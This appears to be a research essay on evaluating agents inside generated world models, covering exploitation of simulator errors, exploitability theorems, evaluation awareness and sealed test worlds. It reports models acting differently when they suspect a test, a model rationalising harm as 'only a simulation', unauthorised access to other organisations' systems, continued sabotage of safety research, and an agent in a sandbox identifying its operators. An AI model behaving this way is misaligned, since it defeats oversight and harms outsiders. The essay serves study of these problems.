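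Robot policies that act on camera images show that the problem remains. *WoVR* (2026) gives an example where the world model generates a successful grasp but the real robot fails when it carries out the task. Its successor, *WoVR+* (2026), warns that too much randomness in the robot's actions during practice can make such errors worse. This is compatible with the Doom result, where the randomness was in the model's predictions and made the model's errors harder for the agent to rely on. Random actions can take the model into situations it has not learned.

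### Testing an agent, choosing one and training one

A world model's errors distort an agent's scores more when developers use those scores to improve the agent. They distort scores least when a tester runs a finished agent trained elsewhere, because the agent hasn't adapted to this model's errors. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight finished robot policies this way. Their success rates in a conventional simulator ranged from 29.3 to 85.0 per cent. From the same 300 starting positions, the world model ranked all eight correctly, and its predicted success rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points. A finished agent can still benefit from errors by accident. *WorldGym* (2025) suggests that false successes are more likely when a policy's actions are unlike those in the model's training data, which would explain the inflated scores of the noisy policies that Quevedo and colleagues tested.

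Choosing the best of many agents by their simulated scores already inflates the winner's score, even if nobody trains an agent in the model. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an agent, each of which would reach the red mushroom in 50 per cent of runs in a real wood. The world model's errors help some versions and hinder others, which spreads their success rates with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each version gets 100 rollouts, which adds a sampling error of about 5 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2+5^2} \approx 11.2$ points. The highest of 20 normally distributed numbers is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about

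$$50 + 1.87 \times 11.2 \approx 71 \text{ per cent}.$$

The developer might suspect luck and run the winner many more times in the same world model. This removes the sampling error but leaves the model's error in place:

| Versions compared | Winner's score | Winner's score after many new rollouts in the same model | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 71% | 67% | 50% |
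| 100 | 78% | 72% | 50% |

Choosing by simulated score is still useful when the agents' true success rates differ. If the 20 true rates also had a standard deviation of 10 points, the agent with the highest simulated score would score 78 per cent on average and have a true success rate of about 62 per cent. The developer would get a better agent than one picked at random, but its score would exaggerate the gain.

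Training repeats this selection many times, each round starting from what the last one selected. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect with planners, programs that use a world model to search for a good sequence of actions. In each round, a common planner tries 300 sequences in the world model, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end nearest the goal, and draws new ones similar to them. After every round, Tian and colleagues ran the plan in the environment itself, a conventional simulator. In a task that required going through a door between two rooms, the plans succeeded on 56 per cent of problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, even though the model predicted that they would end closer and closer to the goal.

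The damage varied across the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8 per cent or less.

Practice in a world model can also work well, as Dreamer 4 showed in Minecraft. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that Dreamer 4 did better in the real game than agents trained only to imitate recordings, so whatever errors it exploited didn't outweigh what it learned. Its early imitation training probably kept it close to situations its world model could predict. SIMA 2 also practised in a world model, Genie 3, but was later tested in the same model, without a comparable check elsewhere.

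### When two policies change places

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives exploitation a mathematical definition. Let $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in the real environment, with later rewards counting for less, and let $J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$ be the same quantity in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

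$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi).$$

Anyone who chooses between these two policies by their scores in the model will choose the worse one. The definition concerns only the order of the policies, so a model whose only error is to halve every reward is not exploitable. A model with only small errors can still be exploitable if those errors reverse the order of two policies.

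The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy together with every policy made by slightly changing its action probabilities. Unless every policy earns the same reward, the model either ranks all the policies in the set exactly as reality does or reverses the order of at least one pair.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change increases the real reward but reduces the model's reward, the two rewards rank the policies before and after it in opposite orders. To rule out such changes, both rewards must rise fastest in the same direction at every point, which forces them to rank all policies identically. Restricting the comparison to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the result also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best.

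An evaluator usually compares a handful of agents, and the theorem doesn't apply to such a finite set. Some finite sets are safe with any world model. One of the paper's examples has two states and two actions, which can be pictured as two rooms and two keys. The first key earns a reward in the first room, and the second key earns one in the second room. One policy always presses the right key, one always presses the wrong key, and one always presses the first key. A world model ranks these three policies correctly however badly it predicts movement between the rooms. But the paper gives no general rule for recognising safe sets, and it suggests that a simple one is unlikely to exist.

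Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reversal counts only if the two policies differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in both worlds. Let $\delta$ be the model's worst error, the largest total variation distance between its prediction and reality for any state and action. No such reversal exists if the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the total, is at most

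$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

A known result limits the model's error in the total reward of any one policy. If two policies rank in opposite orders in the two worlds, by more than $\varepsilon$ in each, the model's errors on them must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one error must exceed $\varepsilon$. The formula gives the longest horizon at which the limit rules out such an error.

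With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is about 33 steps, or 1.4 seconds at 24 frames a second. Doubling the horizon requires either tolerating reversals about four times as large or cutting the model's worst error to about a quarter of its current size. As with the $H\varepsilon$ bound on success rates, typical errors should be much smaller than the worst case.

An evaluator can't simply calculate a safe horizon for Genie 3. The theory assumes a finite number of states and actions and an agent that observes the whole state, whereas SIMA 2 sees only frames. Measuring $\delta$ would also require finding the model's worst error anywhere. If the model always opens a door in even one situation where the real door always stays locked, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$ steps. Finally, a landscape that exists only in Genie 3 has no $J_{\text{real}}$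 to compare the model with, unless the evaluator names a place where the agent's skill is supposed to work.

The theorem still matters in practice, because a world model that ranked eight finished policies correctly may misrank the next two. This is especially likely if those two were trained inside the model, since training makes the kind of small adjustments that the proof uses. But the theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists, not that training will find one or that the agent will lose much if it does.

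### Training the simulator against its exploiters

Developers normally train a world model to reduce its average prediction error. A model could be right in 99 per cent of cases and wrong about one event that an agent can learn to bring about again and again. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore propose a different aim:

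$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\bigl|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\bigr|.$$

Here $V_\pi(M)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in the real environment $M$, and $V_\pi(\hat M)$ is its value in the simulator $\hat M$. The formula describes a game between two players. One looks for the policy with the largest gap between these two values, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that gap.

Trying every policy would be impossible, so their method searches for errors directly. A network called a critic learns to distinguish the simulator's predictions from actual outcomes. An exploring policy then acts in the real environment and earns a reward for reaching the places where the critic detects errors. The simulator trains on what the explorer finds, and the process repeats. Dann and colleagues prove that, if values change smoothly enough from state to state, the simulator's largest error in evaluating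 any policy is at most a constant times the total error that the best possible explorer could collect.

Their guarantee for a trained simulator also depends on coverage, meaning the training data must include the situations that the policies of interest will reach. If an agent later reaches a part of the world that the explorer never visited, the guarantee does not apply there.

Dann and colleagues first measured prediction errors in five control tasks, such as making a simulated one-legged robot hop. The initial data contained few examples of the hardest situations, such as contact with the ground. In those situations, their method's errors were 1.55 to 2.20 times smaller than those of an ordinary simulator. Some of this advantage probably comes from their method having more data, because the ordinary simulator learned only from the initial data. In one task, the pendulum, average error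 across all situations got worse.

The second test is fairer and closer to the problem of exploitation. Each method learned a simulator from a million steps in the original environment. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside each simulator and ran it in the original environment. The policies trained in their method's simulators came close to the best possible reward in all four tasks, while those trained in the ordinary method's simulators failed in three.

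These results are strong for small worlds, but the "real" environments were conventional simulators, and the learned ones predicted lists of positions and speeds instead of pictures. The method also needs an original environment in which the explorer can act, so it wouldn't work for the landscape with the red mushroom.

### Other remedies

One older approach is to train the agent in several world models at once, or to penalise it where they disagree. A trick that works in only one model then earns less reward. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes, but models that learned from the same videos may make the same ones, such as showing a closed door swinging open.

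Another approach is to give generated rollouts less weight in training when they look unreliable. *HaWMPO* (2026) does this for robot policies, using a separate network to estimate how far each rollout departs from plausible behaviour. It reports better results than earlier methods in a conventional simulator. Its designers chose warning signs such as inconsistent depth by hand, so the method may miss other kinds of error. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that a checking model may overlook the same false events that the generator produces.

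Tian and colleagues found that such checks can be hard to build. The world model's prediction of success was about as good as a coin toss at separating plans that failed from plans that worked. A check on the actions did better. They trained a small network to infer, from two successive predicted states, what the actions between them added up to, and the planner avoided plans whose actions didn't match. In the two-room task, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39 to 76 per cent.

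A developer can also keep one world model out of training and use it only for the final test. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains that some such separation is necessary because training adapts the policy to the errors that a test must detect. But a second model helps only if its errors differ from the first's. In the example with 20 equally good versions, the winner would score 50 per cent on average in a second model whose errors were unrelated to the first's, and about 58 per cent if the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5.

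Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examine the same problem in management research. They prove that a second model, trained on separate data and used for evaluation, can still estimate large gains that don't exist, because both models may be biased in the same direction. They also simulate placing refugees in cities, using data constructed so that no method could beat random placement. Standard model-based methods still estimated employment gains of about 60 per cent.

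Checks in the real environment don't share the model's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber recommended returning to the real game repeatedly for more difficult tasks. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) describes this as the usual cycle, in which the agent collects data in the real environment, the world model learns from all the data so far, and the agent trains in the updated model. If the agent finds a trick that works only because of the model's errors, the trick fails in its next real runs, and the model can learn from them. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) applies the cycle to robots and adds recordings of near misses, which world models often show as successes. In *VLAW* (2026), Guo, Lee and colleagues used real runs to correct a world model before generating practice data with it. Their real robot's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points, 11.6 of which they credit to the generated data.

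Real runs that helped to repair the model or choose the agent can't serve as an independent test. Even Ha and Schmidhuber's score of 1,092 is the best of five settings in the real game, so it may be slightly inflated. A developer should therefore set aside some real tasks until the end. For example, a developer could test SIMA 2 before and after its practice in Genie 3, using tasks in a conventional game it has never played. If it had learned only tricks specific to Genie 3, its score in the game would not improve.

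Where no real version exists, a tester can still search deliberately for exploits. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* calls this the most stringent test of a simulator's reliability. The tester trains an agent to score as high as possible in the generated world, then has people check its successful rollouts for moments when it walked through a wall or opened a door without the right key. An ordinary agent might learn the same tricks, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

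### An agent need not know that its world is generated

The Doom agent exploited its world model's errors without recognizing that the world was generated. It chose its actions with a weighted sum, and none of the 1,088 weights represented the difference between a real game and a generated one. Evolution selected the weights that kept the agent alive longest, and some of those happened to produce movements that extinguished fireballs.

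*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the Doom agent in a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning. Another case in the collection involves a circuit instead of an agent. In 2002 researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady electrical rhythm, and deliberately left out the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. The algorithm produced a circuit that worked as a radio receiver, picked up signals from nearby computers and earned a nearly perfect score. It scored well because the scoring rule didn't check where the signal came from, not because the circuit held any beliefs about the laboratory.

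An agent's written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to whether it is exploiting a world model. SIMA 2 could write, apparently sincerely, that it is walking to the blue door while taking a route that works only because the cabin wall isn't solid. An agent could also recognise that a scene is generated and still walk round the wall to the door.

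## Can the agent tell that its world is generated, and does it matter?

It seems natural to say that SIMA 2 doesn't know the landscape with the red mushroom is generated. That can mean any of four things:

1. Nothing in the agent's input states that the world is generated.
2. The frames contain no clue from which any agent could work it out.
3. The frames contain clues, but this agent has not learned to notice them.
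4. The agent notices the clues, but they don't change what it does.

The interface guarantees at most the first of these claims. SIMA 2 receives frames and a prompt that includes its current instruction, and neither comes with a label naming the program that made the frames. But a tester could reveal that the world is generated by writing an instruction such as "walk to the mushroom in this simulated forest". A watermark in the corner of every frame would also reveal it. The other three claims depend on the quality of the frames, the agent's training and its behaviour, so they need separate evidence.

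### Identical inputs lead to identical behaviour

In one case, no agent can act on the difference, however capable it is. Suppose a generated wood and a real wood start with the same probabilities for the first frame and, after every possible history and action, give the same probabilities for the next one. The instruction is also the same. In environment $E$, the probability of a whole history is

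$$P_E(h_T) = p_E(o_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p_E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The policy $\pi$ is the same in both woods because the agent is the same, and the other factors are equal by assumption. Each history therefore has the same probability in both. The agent is as likely to reach the mushroom, bump into a tree, or write "this looks fake" in one wood as in the other. What produced the frames doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect the agent only through the frames.

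It follows that if an agent behaves differently in the two woods, beyond what chance explains, something in its inputs differed. (Delays count as a difference if the agent can measure them.)

Actual world models only approximate this. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the two distributions of whole histories. If a coin toss decides which wood a history comes from, the best possible guess about its source is right with probability $(1+D)/2$. When each next-frame distribution is off by at most $\varepsilon$, $D$ is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$ after $H$ frames, by the same derivation as for success rates. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 24 frames a second, the upper limit on correct guesses rises from 59 per cent after eight seconds to 88 per cent after a minute, because a longer run can give an agent more evidence.

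A world can be easy to recognise as generated and still be good for testing navigation. If every leaf had a slightly wrong texture, a detector trained on such textures could tell from a single frame that the world was generated, but the route to the mushroom would be the same.

### Clues in the frames and in the controls

Valevski and colleagues' human raters were at best slightly better than chance at telling short clips of Doom from clips of its generated imitation, while the researchers themselves often needed only seconds. The generated game therefore contained clues that the raters had mostly not learned to notice. This result comes from people watching one early model, so it doesn't show what an agent would notice in Genie 4.

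An agent that acts has evidence that a viewer of clips lacks, because it can compare the frames with the keys it pressed. It could also experiment. In the imitation of Doom, it could shoot at nothing and see whether an enemy appears. In the forest with the two cabins, it could turn away from the blue door for half a minute and turn back, or walk into the cabin wall.

To benefit from such experiments, the agent has to remember enough and know what to expect. An agent that keeps only four seconds of frames can't notice that a door has changed since half a minute ago unless it made a note of the door. Strange physics isn't conclusive, because a character who floats could be in an ordinary game. Space Engineers, one of the games in which SIMA Team trained SIMA 2, has a jetpack and gravity that varies from place to place. Training in games also didn't reward SIMA 2 for working out what kind of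 program produced the frames. Its Gemini model was very probably trained on text about simulations and world models, but it is unknown whether SIMA 2 connects any of that to the frames while playing.

No published study seems to have tested whether an agent acting in a generated world can tell that it is generated. The closest evidence comes from *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark in which general-purpose models control robots in a conventional simulator. The models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic. They may still have been able to tell, since a model moving a robot arm has little reason to comment on the graphics. Asking them directly might get a different answer.

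Unfamiliar frames can also change an agent's behaviour simply because they are unfamiliar. In the Gemini Robotics trials, a coloured cloth behind the objects reduced a policy's success, which can be explained without supposing that the policy believed anything about the cloth. Smeared leaves in a generated wood could make SIMA 2 overlook the mushroom in the same way. A lower score in a generated world is therefore not evidence that the agent has detected that the world is generated.

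Artificial images don't always cause such trouble. *ENACT* (2025) uses pictures from a simulator to test how well vision-language models understand the effects of actions. It also includes 960 questions based on real videos of a kitchen, a dinner table and a workspace. One large model, InternVL3.5, was tested on these and showed no significant gap in performance between simulated and real images. This only weakly supports the idea that SIMA 2 would be unaffected, because answering questions about pictures is different from steering, and a simulator's pictures don't drift.

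### Models that suspect a test

Most of the evidence about what models notice concerns *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a test. Recognising a simulation is a different ability, because a company can test a robot in a real street or run a simulation for planning without testing anyone.

*SayDo* measured evaluation awareness by having a language model check the reasoning that models wrote during hazardous tasks. This classifier found signs of suspicion in 19 per cent of single-request episodes and in 6 per cent of episodes in which the model controlled a robot in a closed loop. A classifier from a different model family gave similar rates. Most of the suspicious episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning was available only as summaries, which contained no sign of suspicion, and OpenAI's GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely to judge.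 The percentages therefore count only suspicion that appeared in text the researchers could read.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. The two other open-weight models (models that anyone can download) also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. *SayDo* warns that if this holds more generally, tests in simulation will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in deployment.

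The more often a model is suspicious, the larger the underestimate. If suspicion itself reduced unsafe actions from 39 to 24 per cent, and a model were suspicious in a share $k$ of its episodes, the measured rate would be $0.24k + 0.39(1-k)$. That is 37.5 per cent if the model is suspicious in one episode in ten, close to the 39 per cent expected without suspicion, but 25.5 per cent if it is suspicious in nine out of ten.

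But a blatantly dangerous request could make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse, without either reaction causing the other. In one episode, a model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct behaviour. It then guessed that the tester probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured. Its reasoning shows that it was trying to please the tester but was unsure how.

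*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that models could tell evaluation from deployment when prompted to. But they couldn't reliably distinguish runs in a realistic *scaffold*, the software through which a model works, from records of real deployment. Careful imitation of the surroundings can therefore remove many of the clues that give a test away.

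It is easy to leave clues in a test environment. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw, placed in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures. An agent that receives only frames and returns only key presses has no files to search and no network to query, so it has far fewer ways to make such discoveries. This is an advantage of generated worlds for testing behaviour, but they can't disguise a contrived situation. A pair of scissors lying on an open laptop, followed by an instruction to close the laptop, may look like a test however good the picture is.

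Results can be impossible to interpret when a model is highly aware that it is in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated an Anthropic model that had acted against real people during a security test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of one analysis because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the conclusions. They also found that evidence that the target was real did not lower the Anthropic model's rate of attack.

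Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this was "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning toward whatever conclusion allows the task to continue. If so, "this is only a simulation" can be an excuse for an action the model would have taken anyway. A tester who reads that sentence in an agent's reasoning can't assume that the agent would have behaved better in a real environment.

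### When suspicion matters

An agent's belief about whether its world is generated hardly matters for its navigation score. The shortest route to the blue door is the same whether the forest is real or generated, and an agent that wants to get there has no reason to take a worse one. The belief might matter if it leads the agent to do badly on purpose to hide its abilities, or to walk at a wall because it expects to pass through generated walls. A tester has to look for errors in the world model in any case, because agents can exploit them without recognising that the world is generated, as the Doom agent did.

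Awareness matters much more when the test is about how an agent behaves when its actions have consequences. Suppose somebody's picnic, with china plates, lies between the agent and the blue door. Walking round it costs the agent a little time, $c$. Walking across it does damage $L$, but only if the picnic is real, and the agent gives that a probability $q$. An agent that weighs the two takes the detour if

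$$qL > c.$$

Suppose walking across a real picnic does damage of 50, and walking round it is a loss of 1. If the agent is 90 per cent sure the picnic is real, the expected damage is 45, so it walks round. If it is only 1 per cent sure, the expected damage is 0.5, so it walks across. The agent cares about the plates equally in both cases, but a tester who sees only the second would call it careless.

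Suppose the agent also thinks, with probability $g$, that a tester is watching and will impose a penalty $G$ for damage. It then takes the detour if $qL + gG > c$. An agent that doesn't care about the plates, with $L = 0$, will still walk round them and look careful if the expected penalty $gG$ exceeds $c$. Believing that the world is simulated can have the opposite effect and make a careful agent look careless. An agent in a generated world may hold both beliefs, and the tester won't know which has the larger effect.

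SIMA 2 may not consider whether its world is real. It learned to act in games, including Goat Simulator 3, in which the player is a goat that causes havoc. If it trampled the picnic, it might be doing what players do in such games. The result would still be useful to anyone planning to use the same agent to control a robot, because an agent can act out of habit without any belief about whether the plates are real. In the Veo safety tests, the robot policy acted unsafely in real scenes in the same ways it had in generated ones.

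Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because some deployed models also say they are in a simulation. A model can also have good reason to believe this and still be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An agent that is careful only when it thinks the world is real is therefore dangerous whenever it is misinformed.

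Good behaviour from an agent that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the test may be the reason for it. In April 2026, AISI examined whether models would continue an attempt, already under way, to sabotage safety research. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time and its Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution about these results, partly because evaluation awareness is increasing. The rate of zero could mean that Opus 4.7 wouldn't continue such sabotage in any setting, or only that it wouldn't do so in anything resembling a test.

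### Sealed worlds

One proposed solution is to raise the AI in a world where it never acquires the idea of a simulation. Jacob Cannell described this in an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). He calls such a world a *simbox*, short for "simulation sandbox". It is meant to test whether an AI design produces agents that are both capable and altruistic.

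The agents would grow up inside the simbox and know nothing else. Cannell would set it in a low-technology fantasy world with magic, so that the agents lacked even the concepts of computation and simulation. Human judges could observe the world and inspect the agents' thoughts, but almost no outside information would reach the agents. In the final test, an agent that had gained power over its world would choose between keeping that power and giving up its own life to bring back all the others.

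Cannell worries more that an agent will believe its life is a test than that it will escape. If it expects a reward in an afterlife for good conduct, it has a selfish reason to behave well, and the judges can't tell whether it is altruistic. This incentive is the $gG$ term in the formula, with a god in place of the tester. Cannell therefore wants worlds whose religions don't include divine judgement of altruism. A later post in favour of the idea, *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, also makes it a central condition that the AI believes nobody outside is watching or judging it.

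SIMA 2 in a Genie 3 world doesn't meet these conditions. Its Gemini model learned from text written by people who know what a computer is, and simulations are a common topic in that text. Genie 3 is also a problem because it learned from video and might put a wristwatch or a power line in a medieval village, where an agent that was supposed to know nothing of the modern world would see it.

Keeping modern knowledge out also slows training. Beren, a commenter on Cannell's essay, objected that present models learn quickly because they can use everything people have already written. Agents in a simbox would need a substitute, which might mean simulating a society for years, and a competitor could release an untested AI in the meantime. Cannell replied that an agent might need about 20 years of experience, but that running many copies in parallel could shorten the time a hundredfold, to around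 ten weeks. He would also allow books into the simbox if they fitted its world. His estimate assumes that the copies can pool what they learn, and nobody has built a simbox on this scale to test it.

An even harder objection, raised in the same discussion by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, is that the AI would have to be trained again for the real world. Cannell accepts that a simbox tests designs more than individual agents. But the agent that people eventually used would have read about simulations, tests and its own developers, and might behave differently for that reason. Another reader worried that a set of test worlds can include only a small part of what an AI might meet. A design that produced altruists in a hundred fantasy kingdoms would be encouraging, but a simbox can't test whether that result would carry over to a modern AI.

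Others doubt that the deception would last. In *Closing the feedback loop on AI safety research*, a forum discussion, one participant says the consensus view is that an AI could infer that it was in a simulation and change its behaviour. *Distinguishing test from training* considers a superintelligence that measures how much computing power its world contains, which would expose a small simulation. The simulation's operators could in principle give it false memories of having made the measurement, but they would have to catch every such check. Cannell answers that agents without the relevant concepts would not think to check. That is plausible for an agent of roughly human ability raised in a village, but much less so for one far more intelligent than its testers. The argument hardly applies to a present-day agent built on a language model, because the model already has those concepts.

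### Varying the frames and the statement separately

A tester who can't keep an agent from knowing that its world is generated can still measure how much that knowledge matters. The experiment needs to vary where the frames come from independently of what the agent is told about them.

For the real frames, the tester mounts a camera on a small remote-controlled vehicle in a garden, and a program converts the agent's key presses and mouse movements into driving commands. For the generated frames, the tester gives Genie 4 a photograph from the same camera as its opening picture. The two set-ups should match as closely as possible in speed, turning rate, picture quality and timing, and each run should last well under a minute. In both gardens, a picnic blanket with old plates lies on the direct route to a blue door, with room to go round it.

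The agent's prompt contains either "Source: live camera" or "Source: simulation", assigned at random, so half the statements are false. The wording should be this dull because an emphatic "this is real" might itself make the agent suspicious. The tester records how often the agent reaches the door and how often it drives over the blanket. These are four patterns that the second measure could show, with invented figures:

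| Pattern | Generated frames, "simulation" | Generated frames, "live camera" | Real frames, "simulation" | Real frames, "live camera" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Statement only | 40% | 12% | 40% | 12% |
| Frames only | 40% | 40% | 12% | 12% |
| Statement matters only with real frames | 40% | 38% | 36% | 12% |

If nothing has an effect, the agent's conduct in the generated garden is a fair guide to its conduct in the real one, at least for picnics. The tester wouldn't learn whether the agent failed to notice the difference or noticed it and behaved the same way, but doesn't need to know that to predict the agent's conduct.

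If the agent's behaviour depends only on what the prompt says about whether the world is real, and not on clues in the frames, a tester could use generated worlds to study how it behaves, provided the prompt matched the one in deployment. The agent would also be dangerous in a real place that somebody had mislabelled as a simulation.

An effect of the frames alone is harder to interpret. The agent may have recognised that the garden was generated and ignored a label it knew to be false, or it may have failed to recognise a blurry blanket. To separate these explanations, the tester can tell the agent to drive to the blanket. If it finds the blanket less often in the generated garden than in the real one, poor recognition is a likely cause. Other runs could use real frames distorted by a filter, which are unfamiliar but not generated. If the agent drives over the blanket as often in these runs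 as in the generated garden, unfamiliarity is enough to explain the result.

The last pattern would be the best evidence that the agent detects generated frames. The "live camera" label makes the agent more careful when the frames are real, reducing the rate by 24 points, but reduces it by only 2 points when they are generated, as if the agent could tell the label was false. With 200 runs in each of the four conditions, the 22-point difference between these reductions would have a standard error of about 6.4 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The tester would still need the blanket check, because an agent that can't see the blanket can't avoid it, whatever the label.

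The experiment should also include a group that gets no statement, since most agents will run without one. After each run, the tester can ask a copy of the agent whether the garden was real. The answer would show what the agent can detect when asked, but it can't replace the record of where the agent drove, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that models' answers and actions often don't match.
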